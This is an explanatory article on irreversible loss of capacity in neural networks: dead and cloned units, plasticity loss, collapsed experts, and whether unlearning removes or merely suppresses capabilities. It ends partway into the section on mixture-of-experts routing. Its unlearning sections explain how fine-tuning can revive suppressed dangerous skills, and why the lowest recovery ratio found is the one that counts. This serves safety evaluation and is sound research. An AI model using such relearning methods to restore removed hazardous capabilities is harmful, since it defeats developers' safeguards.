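# Irreversible loss of capacity in neural network training, and whether fine-tuning can permanently remove a capability

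## What a network can lose in training, and what counts as irreversible

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, and training adjusts them until the function does something useful. Training mostly adds abilities, but it can also remove them, and it can reduce the network's ability to learn anything further, which is a less visible loss. Some of these losses are accidents of long training, while others are deliberate, as when developers of language models try to remove skills that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer. In either case, the practical question is whether the loss is permanent or whether more training, by the developer or anyone else with a copy of the model, can restore what was lost.

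### Units, weights and gradient steps

A neural network is built from units, also called neurons. A unit multiplies each of its inputs x₁, x₂, … by a weight and adds the products to a constant b, called the bias, which gives the sum z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b. It then outputs f(z), where f is a fixed function called the activation function. A common activation function, ReLU (rectified linear unit), returns z when z is positive and zero otherwise. Units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that in an image model, the first layers may respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects.

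Training needs a score. The loss is a number that is high when the network's outputs are wrong; for a language model, it is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight, showing how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew. A gradient step moves every weight a little way downhill:

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

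Here θ is all the weights and biases, ∇L(θ) is the gradient, and η is the learning rate, which controls the size of the step. Training repeats this step on successive batches of examples. The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into steps. Plain gradient descent uses the formula unchanged, while Adam, a popular alternative, rescales the step for each weight using a running record of past gradients.

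By the chain rule, the gradient for any weight feeding into a unit contains the factor f′(z), the slope of the activation function f at the unit's summed input z. For ReLU, that factor is zero whenever z is negative. Researchers call a unit dead if z is negative on every training example, because its incoming weights then get no gradient and stop changing.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and unlearning

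Developers first pretrain a language model on billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months, which gives it a broad base of knowledge. They then fine-tune it, using the same gradient step on a much smaller and more carefully chosen dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers reward outputs that people prefer and penalise the others. Safety fine-tuning applies either method to make a model refuse harmful requests or avoid harmful behaviour.

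Unlearning aims to remove the knowledge itself from the model. The crudest method, gradient ascent, reverses the training step on a "forget set" of examples to raise the loss on them. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on other data to preserve the model's other capabilities. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes the activations that forget-set text produces at one layer towards a random direction.

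In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) separate two aims that the word "unlearning" covers. The first, which they call untraining, is to undo the effect of particular examples, such as the records of a person who has asked a company to delete them. The second is to remove a whole behaviour or concept that the examples illustrate. If someone deletes two pictures of circles from a dataset that contains many, a model retrained without those two will still recognise circles, so the untraining has succeeded but the capability remains. Removing the capability means matching a model that never saw a circle. Removing a dangerous skill is a problem of the second kind, and the natural standard for success is a model that never learned the skill.

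### Four losses that look alike

A network that does badly on a test may have forgotten a task, lost the ability to learn, had a capability suppressed, or had it removed. A single test score can look much the same in all four cases.

**Forgetting** is a drop in performance on something the network used to do. For example, a network that learns to play one Atari game and then trains on a second might no longer be able to play the first. Severe forgetting is called catastrophic forgetting, and many researchers once thought it was inevitable in neural networks. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, reduced it by slowing down learning on the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. The term "forgetting" doesn't specify a cause. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*,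 argued that the cause in language models is often a disrupted link between the task and knowledge the model still has. They call this *spurious forgetting*, and *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) notes that brief training on a few old examples can undo it.

**Loss of plasticity** is a decline in a network's ability to learn new tasks from new data within a fixed amount of training. It can happen while performance on old tasks holds up. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models on repeated cycles of eight languages. After each cycle, they copied the model and gave the copy the same amount of training on Vietnamese. At every model size, later copies eventually learned Vietnamese less efficiently than earlier ones. Vietnamese was not among the eight languages, so this decline was a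 reduced ability to learn rather than forgetting.

**Suppression** leaves the capability in the weights but stops the model from showing it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, pretrained a small model on English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model almost entirely stopped producing French well before the hundredth step. When they put French back into the training data at that stage, the model immediately produced it again. Relearning became markedly harder only after about a hundred steps, when the model's internal representations of French began to erode.

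**Removal** means that the weights no longer carry the capability. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition for single facts. Take a question whose answer nobody could work out from other knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or in 1949. Let Y be the answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning procedure. The procedure has removed the fact if and only if

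I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Put differently, if the true answer had been 1949, the weights after unlearning should not have come out predictably different. The sure way to get there is to retrain a model with the fact left out of the data, which for a large model is far too expensive to do routinely.

Suppression and removal are the hardest pair to tell apart. In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) created examples of both to see which tests could distinguish them. He invented 156 people, each with a birth city, and trained two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B-Base, on the cities of 108 of them. To represent removal, he repeated the training from the same base model but left out 48 of the 108 records. To represent suppression, he took a model trained on all 108 records and applied an unlearning method to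 its upper layers only. The lower layers stayed frozen, so they still held the facts by construction.

The suppressed and never-taught models were almost indistinguishable by their answers. Kaleem measured the probability that a randomly chosen fact scores higher in the suppressed model than in the never-taught one, and found it was between 0.52 and 0.55, where 0.5 is chance. He then fine-tuned both on half of the 48 people and tested them on the other half. The suppressed models gained more, and the measure rose to between 0.65 and 0.80. Relearning therefore revealed suppressed facts that the behavioural test had missed, although these are small models with one-word facts, and freezing the lower layers is only one way to hide something.

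### Four grades of irreversibility

With enough data and computing power, anyone can reset a network's weights to random values and train it again, so no loss is irreversible in an absolute sense. The term is useful only when it refers to a specific recovery procedure, including the data, optimiser and number of steps. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) call forgetting irreversible if a large drop in performance remains after brief fine-tuning on a dataset no bigger than the forget set. In their experiments, recovery was fastest with data from the forget set itself and slower with related or unrelated text. A capability judged irreversibly lost by this test might still be recovered with ten times as much fine-tuning.

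Losses can be sorted into four grades:

1. The loss persists as long as training continues with the same data and the same optimiser.
2. The loss persists under plain gradient descent whatever the data.
3. The loss yields only to outside intervention, such as adding random noise or resetting some of the weights.
4. Recovery costs as much as learning from the start.

A single ReLU unit that reads the brightness of two pixels, each between 0 and 1, shows how the lower grades differ. With weights of 1 and 1 and a bias of −1.5, its sum is negative on any image where the two values add up to less than 1.5. Training only on such dark images will never revive the unit, but a few bright images will, so the loss is grade 1. If the weights are instead −1 and −1 and the bias is −0.5, the sum is negative for every possible image. No data can then produce a gradient, so the loss reaches grade 2. Switching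 to Adam does not help for long, because once its record of past gradients has faded, it has only zeros to rescale. Something other than the gradient has to move the weights, so the loss reaches grade 3.

Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025), in *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, give a general description of such traps as regions of weight space where the gradient at every point runs along the region and never out of it. If the region is flat, gradient descent that enters it stays inside. If it is curved, a step of finite length can overshoot the edge. They separate traps that depend on the particular data from traps that hold for any data, and concentrate on the latter. They call these states irreversible, meaning that gradient descent alone cannot leave them, and show that a little noise in the gradients can start an escape. They also name weight decay, a common addition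 to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, as a possible exception for one family of traps, those in which units have become copies of each other.

Grade 4 is a different kind of claim, about how much training it takes to recover what was lost. A capability can reach this grade even in a network where every unit works and nothing is trapped, because the existing weights make relearning no faster than training from scratch. Conversely, a unit can be stuck at grade 3 while the network performs well without it. A finding about units therefore does not determine the grade of a lost capability, and each kind of loss has to be graded separately, from a single dead unit to a dangerous skill that a developer has tried to delete.

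### Recovery time and the never-trained control

Testing for grade 4 takes two measurements. The recovery time is the number of training steps that a stated procedure needs to bring a capability back to a stated level. The same procedure then goes to a never-trained control, a comparable model that never learned the capability. The quantity of interest is the ratio:

R = (steps for the model that lost the capability) / (steps for the never-trained control)

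Suppose a model stops answering chemistry questions after unlearning, and fine-tuning brings it back to 80% accuracy in 50 steps, while a control that never learned chemistry needs 5,000. The ratio of these step counts is 0.01, so the model almost certainly retained the chemistry. If a different unlearning method leaves a model that needs 4,800 steps, the ratio is 0.96, which suggests removal, but only under that fine-tuning procedure. With another learning rate or another set of chemistry texts, the same model might recover in 600 steps while the control still needs thousands. The lowest ratio anyone has found is the one that counts, because an outsider trying to revive the skill can use any procedure that works.

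The idea has precedents in psychology and machine unlearning. Psychologists have long used "savings" in relearning to detect memories that recall tests miss. In machine unlearning, the Anamnesis Index compares the relearning time of an unlearned model with that of a model trained from scratch without the data. In the usual reading, given in *CovarNav* (2023), a value of 1 is ideal, a value well below 1 means that information remains, and a value well above 1 may mean that the unlearning heavily altered the model.

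Measured ratios can be much higher than 0.01. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) taught invented facts to a model with 1.5 billion parameters, then trained it on about 3,000 other facts until it had partly forgotten the originals. Restoring an original fact took about 18% fewer updates than teaching a fact the model had never seen, a ratio of roughly 0.82. That figure compares two different pools of facts. In a stricter comparison, Zhou used the same facts in two versions of the model. Both were familiar with the names and the possible answers, but only one had ever learned the connection between them, and it relearned faster in all three runs. So a ratio not far below 1 can still reflect a trace of earlier learning.

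The interpretation of relearning time depends largely on the control. A network with random weights is easy to obtain, but it has to learn everything the capability rests on. To answer chemistry questions in French, it must first learn French, so almost any pretrained model will learn faster and appear to have retained hidden knowledge. A fair control shares everything except the capability, and for a large model that can mean a second pretraining run. Deeb and Roger object to relearning time because, without a reliable baseline, a step count cannot show whether information was hidden or removed. They add that the measure fails against methods designed to make fine-tuning slow, and a good control does not fix that. Their own test avoids the baseline by fine-tuning on some of the forgotten facts and checking whether others, which cannot be guessed from them, also come back.

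Ratios of 1 and above also need careful interpretation. Luo and colleagues also trained networks on an artificial grammar with four levels of rules, used fine-tuning to suppress some of the rules, and measured how long the networks took to relearn them. A network with random weights learned the lowest level in very few steps. The fine-tuned network always took longer to relearn that level, even while its internal representations of the suppressed rules were intact, because training first had to undo the suppression. The ratio was therefore above 1 even though the capability was still there. At the three higher levels, the fine-tuned network was clearly faster than the one with random weights, but this advantage shrank as fine-tuning continued. By the end of a very long run, the representations were gone, and only the topmost level was still faster to relearn than to learn from random weights.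 This comparison rests on a single run, but it shows that a high ratio can come from strong suppression as well as from real loss. It can also come from damaged plasticity, which can be checked by training both models on an unrelated new task and seeing whether the one that lost the capability is slow there too.

The result of a relearning test can also depend on the data. In *UNO* (2025), image generators had 50 updates to recover a forgotten class. On handwritten digits, the unlearned models recovered less than a control retrained without the class, but on photographs of faces they all recovered more. Fast recovery also means little if the rest of the model has collapsed. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), one unlearned image classifier regained its forgotten class within five passes through the data, but its accuracy was 0% on the classes it was supposed to keep.

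## Dead and duplicate units

The smallest loss of capacity in a network is the loss of a single unit, and it is simple enough to work out by hand. A unit can output zero on every input, or it can become an exact copy of another unit. Gradient descent preserves both defects. In real training, though, other units and the inputs can also change, and whether a defect lasts depends largely on those changes.

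### How a ReLU unit dies

Take a network with one input x and one ReLU unit, whose output is v·max(0, wx + b). The unit's sum is z = wx + b, and v is the weight on its output. Let e be the output minus the target, and let the loss be L = ½e². The chain rule gives three gradients:

∂L/∂w = e · v · f′(z) · x

∂L/∂b = e · v · f′(z)

∂L/∂v = e · max(0, z)

The slope f′(z) is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative, so a negative z makes the first two gradients zero. The third gradient is zero too, because it is multiplied by the unit's output, which is also zero.

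Now set w = 1, b = 0.5 and v = 1, let the inputs lie between 0 and 1, and let the target be 0. Hold v fixed to keep the arithmetic short. At x = 1 the sum is 1.5, the error is 1.5, and the gradients for w and b are both 1.5. One step with a learning rate of 1 gives

w = 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 and b = 0.5 − 1.5 = −1

The new sum is −0.5x − 1, which runs from −1 at x = 0 to −1.5 at x = 1. The unit is now silent on every input in the range. (Training v too would take it to −1.25 in the same step, and the unit would be just as silent.)

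The unit died because the step was too long, as it would be with any learning rate above 0.5. A rate of exactly 0.5 would have brought the output at x = 1 to zero, and any smaller rate would have left the sum there positive and the unit alive.

A dead unit does no harm on the current task, because the target is 0 and the unit outputs 0. If the task changes and the target becomes 1, the error is −1 on every input, but f′(z) is still zero, so the unit's parameters don't change.

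Weight decay does not revive a dead unit if it shrinks w and b by the same factor. Multiplying both by some c slightly below 1 changes the sum to cwx + cb = cz, which has the same sign as before, so the unit stays silent as its weights shrink towards zero. However, developers often exempt biases from decay, and unequal shrinkage can revive some units. For example, a unit with w = −2 and b = 0.5 is silent on inputs between 0.5 and 1, but once decay has brought w alone to −0.9, its sum at x = 0.5 is 0.05. In the worked example, w and b are both negative, so shrinking either one cannot make the sum positive for inputs between 0 and 1.

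A penalty that turns the weight vectors has a better chance of reactivating dead units than one that shrinks the weights. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) describes a penalty that pushes the weight vectors of a layer's units towards right angles with each other. It acts on the weights directly, so when the live units' weights change, the penalty changes the dead units' weights too. This may indirectly make some dead units active again, but it isn't guaranteed to.

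A new kind of input can also restore the gradient. At x = −3 the dead unit's sum is (−0.5)(−3) − 1 = 0.5, so it is active. Whether the update also makes it active on its old range, from 0 to 1, depends on the target. If the target is 2, the error is −1.5, the gradients for w and b are 4.5 and −1.5, and one step of size 1 gives w = −5 and b = 0.5. The unit is then active from 0 up to 0.1. If the target is 0, the same calculation gives w = 1 and b = −1.5, and the unit is still inactive on the whole old range.

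Many units are nearly dead, meaning they are active on so few inputs that they learn very slowly. Douglas and Yu (2018), in *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, analysed a single ReLU unit learning from random inputs. Near the end of training, its error in most directions shrinks by a factor of about 1 − ηp per step, where η is the learning rate and p is the share of inputs on which the unit is active. With η = 0.1, a unit active on half of its inputs halves its remaining error in about 14 steps, while one active on 5% takes about 138. Douglas and Yu concluded that dying ReLUs are mainly a problem of slow learning. However, their analysis covers only units that are still active on some inputs. When p = 0, the factor is 1 and the unit never learns.

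### What kills units

Experiments support the worked example's explanation that a large step can kill a unit. In *Maxwell's Demon at Work*, Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) tracked dead units in ResNet-18, an image classifier, counting each of its 3,904 convolutional filters as a unit. The number of dead units jumped early in training and then levelled off, and more units died at higher learning rates.

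Their explanation is a lopsided random walk. Noisy updates move a live unit's weights back and forth, and sooner or later the weights may cross into the silent region, where the updates stop. In the simplest version of this model, a weight starts at distance w₀ from the boundary and its chance of still being alive after t steps is

erf(w₀ / √(2ηt))

where erf is the error function from statistics. With w₀ = 1 and η = 0.01, that is 68% after 100 steps and 8% after 10,000. Real networks do not keep dying at this rate, because the gradients shrink as the network fits its data, and the noise shrinks with them.

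Dufort-Labbé and colleagues found many more dead units with the Adam optimiser than with gradient descent plus momentum, which averages recent gradients. They suspect the cause is how Adam rescales its steps. Adam divides a running average of the gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. After a long run of near-zero gradients, both averages are close to zero. If a single gradient g then arrives, the usual settings make the first average 0.1g and the second 0.001g², so the weight moves by 0.1/√0.001, or about 3.2 learning rates, almost regardless of how small g is. For g = 0.01, plain gradient descent would have moved it by 0.01 learning rates. The weight can therefore take a sudden long step, and some of those steps will end in the silent region. This explanation is plausible, but Dufort-Labbé and colleagues did not isolate the mechanism experimentally.

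Larger networks can have more dead units without being less accurate. Whitaker and Whitley (2023), in *Synaptic Stripping*, trained fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In a network with two layers of 256 units, 30 of the 512 units died. In one with four layers of 1,024 units, 2,610 of the 4,096 died, but it was still slightly more accurate.

Some networks are dead before training begins. *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets* (2018) analysed ReLU networks whose random starting weights make the output the same for every input. Training can then do little except shift that constant. Rister and Rubin (2020), in *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks*, bounded the probability P that a network with k layers of n units starts out alive:

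(1 − 2^(−n))^k ≤ P ≤ (1 − 2^(−n²−n))^(k−1)

Both bounds follow from the symmetry of the starting weights. If each weight is as likely to be negative as positive, a unit's sum on any given input is negative half the time, and all n units in a layer output zero on that input with probability 2^(−n). The probability that every one of the k layers has at least one active unit on that input is therefore (1 − 2^(−n))^k. This is a lower bound on the probability that the network is alive, because a network is alive if even one input activates every layer. The upper bound counts only layers in which every weight and bias is negative. ReLU outputs are never negative, so such a layer outputs zero whatever the layer below produces.

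For a fixed width, the upper bound falls to zero as depth grows. With two units per layer, a network of 100 layers has at most a 21% chance of being alive, and one of 1,000 layers has less than a one in six million chance. Widening the layers quickly raises these odds. With ten units per layer, a network of 100 layers has at least a 91% chance of being alive. Layers in modern networks have hundreds or thousands of units, so this kind of death is of little practical concern for them. Rister and Rubin add that the danger is reduced further by skip connections, which carry a layer's input around it, and batch normalisation, which re-centres each unit's sum across a batch of examples.

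### How silent units come back

In a deep network, a hidden unit's inputs are the outputs of earlier layers, which keep training, so the unit can receive new inputs even if the dataset never changes. In the worked example, if an earlier layer began to output −3 for some of the old data, instead of a number between 0 and 1, the unit would become active again.

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much revival depends on the rest of the network. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on another model's activations, to split them into features that people can interpret. Each feature is a unit with its own incoming weights, and all of them share one bias vector, which the autoencoder subtracts from its input. If the input has a large average μ, a feature's sum splits into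 a constant and a varying part:

z = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

When w · μ is very negative, the sum never rises above zero for any input, so the feature is silent. Simon and colleagues measured the problem by γ, the size of the average input μ divided by the size of the variation around it. Their formula predicts that with 100,000 sample inputs, about 20% of the features start out silent at γ = 5 and about 42% at γ = 20.

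These features get no gradient, but the shared bias does. As the bias learns the average and subtracts it, the constant shrinks and dead features become active again. On synthetic data with γ = 20, features were still recovering after 2 million steps. When the researchers froze the shared bias, the same features stayed dead for the whole run. At γ = 30 and above, the bias learned so slowly that 75–90% of all features were still dead after 2 million steps. Setting the bias to the average at the start avoided most of this. For AlphaFold3, a protein structure prediction model, it cut the share of features dead at the start from 98% to under 5%.

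These autoencoders also keep only the few strongest features on each input, so a feature can be silent even when its sum is positive. Features silent for this reason returned within about 200,000 steps, as the stronger features that had displaced them shrank. Some of those stronger features then dropped below zero and died, so the total number of dead features didn't reflect the large turnover among them.

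The evidence on revival in ordinary ReLU networks is mixed. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues compared the units that died during training with those that were dead at the end. With momentum, about a quarter of the units that died were active again at the end, but with Adam fewer than 1% were. Most revivals came just after a cut in the learning rate, and most of the revived units soon died again. Removing units as soon as they died made almost no difference to the final accuracy, so the revived units had contributed little to this task. They might have been useful for a later task, but the experiment did not test this.

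Whether a silent unit can be considered dead also depends on when in training it is measured. *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers* (2024) reports a test on a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, trained for a million steps. At step 50,000, about 30% of its hidden units were silent on a batch of data. The researchers could switch these units off for the final 90% of a training run without harm, whereas switching off the same number at random made performance collapse. They warn that very early in training, silence over one batch does not show that a unit is dead. Their test shows that the network could do without the silent units, but not that the units would never have fired again.

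Developers can also revive dead units by changing their weights directly. After every pass through the data, Whitaker and Whitley removed the most negative 10% of the weights feeding each dead unit, which raises the unit's weighted sum when its inputs are positive. In the network with 2,610 dead units, this reduced the number to 53. Test accuracy went from 55.04% to 54.67%, so reviving more than 2,500 units did not improve performance on this task.

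### Smooth activations and dormant units

A simple way to prevent exact death is to use an activation function with some slope everywhere. Leaky ReLU multiplies negative sums by a small number instead of setting them to zero. Lederer (2021), in *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks*, gives 0.01 as the original choice. In the worked example, if the target changes to 1 after the unit dies and training continues at x = 1 with a learning rate of 1, a leaky unit's sum rises by about 0.02 per step. It climbs from −1.5 to zero in about 75 steps, without outside help. Lederer considers it unclear how much dying ReLUs matter in practice, and how much such remedies help.

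Language models mostly use smooth functions such as GELU and Swish. GELU is z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. It approaches zero for very negative sums but never reaches it, so a unit is very unlikely to be completely dead, with a gradient of exactly zero on every input. But the slope at z = −5 is only about −0.000007, and a unit whose z is always near −5 will barely change in any realistic amount of training. Researchers therefore need a measure for units that are almost silent.

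The usual one comes from *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Let A_i be the average size of unit i's output over a sample of inputs, ignoring its sign, and let H be the number of units in its layer. The unit's score is

s_i = A_i / ((A_1 + A_2 + … + A_H) / H)

and the unit is dormant at threshold τ if s_i ≤ τ. In a layer of four units with average outputs of 0.004, 1, 1.4 and 1.6, the layer average is about 1, so the first unit scores about 0.004 and counts as dormant at a threshold of 0.01. With ReLU and τ = 0, the dormant units are exactly those that are silent on the whole sample. For any other threshold the score is relative, and a unit can become dormant because its neighbours' outputs grew while its own stayed the same.

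The same paper proposes ReDo, a method that periodically gives each dormant unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. The zeros keep the reset unit from initially affecting the network's output. The unit can still learn, because the gradient for an outgoing weight is the error times the unit's output, which is no longer zero. Once the outgoing weights change, the incoming weights have a gradient too. Continual backpropagation similarly replaces the units that contribute least.

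A unit with a small output may still be able to learn. A GELU unit whose sum stays close to zero has almost no output, but its slope is about 0.5, so it can still learn. A tanh unit can have a large output and barely learn, because tanh, an older activation function, levels off at −1 and 1. If the unit's sum is always near 5, it outputs almost exactly 1, but its slope is only about 0.0002. *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) found that in newer architectures for reinforcement learning, where a network learns by trial and error, the size of a unit's output was often a poor guide to its ability to learn. Resetting units by their dormancy score failed to restore learning on three simulated tasks in which a dog has to stand, walk or run.

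### The theorem on frozen and cloned units

Joudaki and colleagues treat dead units and duplicate units as two cases of the traps, or invariant sets, described in the previous section.

For frozen units, the theorem assumes that a group of units has zero slope, f′(z) = 0, on every input they receive. The gradient for all their incoming weights is then zero on any batch, so those weights stay constant while the rest of the network trains. This covers dead ReLUs and tanh units so saturated that their slope is practically zero. The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the assumption will keep holding as the data and the earlier layers change. An input of −3 breaks it in the worked example, and a moving bias breaks it in a sparse autoencoder. It is sure to hold only in special cases, such as the two-pixel unit from the previous section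 once its weights and bias are all negative.

The result on cloned units is stronger, because it holds for any data. Divide the units of a network into blocks, with every input and output unit in a block of its own. Units in the same block must share an activation function and have no connections to each other. For any two connected blocks, the theorem requires that:

- every unit in the receiving block gets the same total weight from the sending block;
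- every unit in the sending block gives the same total weight to the receiving block.

The individual weights may differ as long as these totals match, so the result is broader than earlier ones, which required clones to have identical weights.

Suppose the units within each earlier block have equal outputs. Each unit in the next block has the same total weight from each earlier block, so it receives the same sum and produces the same output. This argument repeats layer by layer up to the output. The error signals that travel back from the output are equal within each block for the same reason. The gradient for a weight is the output of the unit it comes from multiplied by the error signal at the unit it goes to, so it is the same for every weight between two given blocks. A gradient step therefore changes all of those weights by the same amount, which keeps the totals equal, and the units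 in each block remain clones.

Suppose a network with two units has the output v₁·max(0, w₁x) + v₂·max(0, w₂x), with w₁ = w₂ = 1 and v₁ = v₂ = 0.5, and is trained on x = 1 with a target of 2 and a learning rate of 0.1. The output is 1, so the error is −1. Each w has a gradient of −0.5 and each v has a gradient of −1, so one step gives w₁ = w₂ = 1.05 and v₁ = v₂ = 0.6. The output rises to 1.26, but the units are still identical. They will stay identical on every later example because units with the same weights receive the same gradients.

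The duplicate pair keeps learning, but only as one unit could. For example, suppose the network must output 1, 0 and 1 at x = −1, 0 and 1. Two different units can do this with max(0, x) + max(0, −x), but two clones cannot, even with biases, because a single ReLU unit's output can only rise or only fall as x increases. The second clone is active and has a healthy gradient, so a test for dead or dormant units would miss the problem.

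Adam doesn't separate two clones if its records for them matched at the start, because their corresponding weights have had the same past gradients and so get the same steps. Weight decay, the possible exception mentioned earlier, also keeps equal totals equal in its plain form, since it multiplies every weight by the same factor. But if the decay term passes through Adam's rescaling, and the clones have different individual weights with the same totals, the steps can make the totals unequal and separate the clones.

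### Getting clones apart

Joudaki and colleagues tested the theorem by deliberately cloning units. They trained a model on CIFAR-10 for 20 passes through the data, then doubled its width by copying its units and rescaling the weights so every copy behaved like the original. They then trained the wide model for another 500 passes, alongside the original for comparison. To see whether the copies were drifting apart, they measured how well the average activity of each block explained the variation in the activity of its units. A score of 1 means the copies are still identical.

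With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which uses a random batch of examples at each step, the wide network could still do only what the narrow one could. Training with Adam did not make the cloned units differ either, in simple fully connected networks or in vision transformers, which apply the transformer architecture to patches of an image. So a network can have twice as many units and still not use the extra ones independently after 500 passes through the training data.

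In the fully connected networks, adding random noise to the gradient for a single step was enough to make the clones start to diverge, even when the noise was only 0.01 times the size of the gradient. Stronger noise generally made them diverge faster. Dropout, which switches off random units at each training step, also worked because it often switches off one clone and leaves the other on.

The two-unit example shows how a small difference can grow. If w₁ starts at 1.01 and the other starting values are unchanged, the outgoing weights v₁ and v₂ start equal but are about 0.6005 and 0.5995 after one step. On the next step, the larger v₁ gives w₁ a larger gradient, so the gap between w₁ and w₂ widens too. Both gaps keep growing while the output is below the target, but more slowly as the error shrinks. Training therefore does little to separate duplicate units in a network that already fits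 its data.

Vision transformers, by contrast, left the invariant set after a small disturbance but did not move far from it. Joudaki and colleagues do not explain why, and they call for more experiments. Clones in a large transformer may therefore separate without going on to learn usefully different things.

### When noise pulls a network in

Random noise freed the clones in those experiments, but Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) showed in *Stochastic Collapse* that the noise from random batches in ordinary training can draw a network toward an invariant set.

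They studied two kinds of invariant set. In one, two units in a layer have identical weights. In the other, a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights are all zero. Training cannot revive such a unit if the activation function has f(0) = 0. This is true of ReLU, and also of GELU and Swish, even though their smoothness protects units from ReLU's dead zone. The unit's output is zero, so its outgoing weights get no gradient, and the outgoing weights are zero, so no error signal reaches the incoming ones.

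The attraction arises because batch noise shrinks near an invariant set. Batch noise is the difference between the gradient on a few examples and the gradient on all of them. Inside the set, no batch can push the weights out, so the noise in that direction is zero. Near the set, each step therefore multiplies the distance θ from the set by a random factor. If that factor is 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability, a typical path shrinks by 10% every two steps, because 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, and approaches zero even though the average factor is 1.05.

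In continuous time, if θ grows at an average rate μ with noise of strength ζθ, its logarithm drifts at the rate μ − ζ²/2. The set attracts when

μ < ζ²/2

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the loss ¼(θ² − μ)², which has minima at θ = ±√μ and a peak between them at θ = 0. Without noise, gradient descent moves away from the peak to one of the minima. With μ = 1 and noise stronger than √2, it collapses onto the peak and stays there. A higher learning rate strengthens the noise in this model, which makes collapse more likely.

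Chen and colleagues trained two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, with GELU in place of ReLU. After at least 100,000 steps, some layers contained large clusters of units with nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights. Higher learning rates usually left fewer distinct units, but the effect of batch size was less regular. They counted two units as identical when the distance between their weights was within 10% of the weights' size, so the networks had approached the invariant sets but were not necessarily inside them.

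Dufort-Labbé and colleagues tested the two kinds of noise separately. They trained a small network on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, updating it with only the noise in each batch's gradient. This killed about as many units as ordinary training did. Gaussian noise, which has the same strength everywhere and moves dead units as well as live ones, left far fewer dead. When they restricted the Gaussian noise to live units, dead units accumulated again. The noise that separated the cloned units resembled the unrestricted Gaussian noise, since it gave every weight its own random push, including weights with identical gradients.

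The collapse can help the network. When Chen and colleagues kept the learning rate high for longer before lowering it, the networks ended up with fewer distinct units and higher test accuracy, probably because the noise removed weak patterns that the networks would otherwise have overfitted. The collapse would do harm later if a new task needed the units that had merged or vanished.

Lowering the learning rate can also reverse the attraction, because it weakens the noise. The set then repels the network, but escape takes longer the closer the network has come to it. If the distance grows by 1% per step, it takes about 460 steps to go from 0.01 to 1 and about 1,390 to go from 0.000001 to 1. A long period of noisy training can therefore bring the network so close to the set that a unit that could recover in principle still has not done so when training stops.

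### What "irreversible" means here

Joudaki and colleagues call these states irreversible, which is accurate for exact clones, within limits. Neither plain gradient descent nor Adam with the same optimizer state for each clone can separate them, whatever the dataset. Exact clones therefore belong in grade 3, where only outside intervention works, but they are a mild case because one slightly noisy step can be enough to separate them. Many standard training setups include dropout, which adds such noise even when nobody intends it to separate clones.

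Dead units vary more in grade. Most are at grade 1, because a change in the data or in an earlier layer can make them active again, though this seldom happens under Adam. The all-negative two-pixel unit and a silent feature in a sparse autoencoder with a frozen bias are both at grade 3. A silent unit's grade depends on more than the properties of the unit itself. Replacing a dead unit with a fresh one is easy in every case, but it restores only the ability to learn, not what the old unit had learned.

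The theorem also concerns units that are exactly dead or exactly duplicated, while experiments usually use looser criteria. In their experiments on sequences of tasks, Joudaki and colleagues counted a unit as dead if its output was practically zero on more than 95% of examples, and two units as duplicates if the similarity of their activations was above 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match. A unit that is active on 4% of examples counts as dead by this definition but still receives a gradient from those examples.

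When a small disturbance moves a network off an invariant set, gradient descent pushes it back if the loss rises in every direction away from the set. If the loss falls in some direction, a disturbance in that direction grows, and the network can escape. Joudaki and colleagues found that the sets in their experiments often had such a direction. They leave open whether a network that has escaped can find solutions as good as those of a network trained from fresh random weights.

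## Collapsed experts in mixture-of-experts models

Most neural networks run every input through all of their weights. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of its layers with sets of smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each input. This reduces the computation needed to run a very large model, but it also means the model can lose capacity without any dead units. If the model stops sending inputs to an expert, that expert stops learning, even if every unit inside it works.

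### How a router chooses experts

A component called the router makes a separate choice for each token, which is a word or part of a word. It gives each expert i a score q_i, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_i = e^(q_i) / (e^(q_1) + e^(q_2) + … + e^(q_n))

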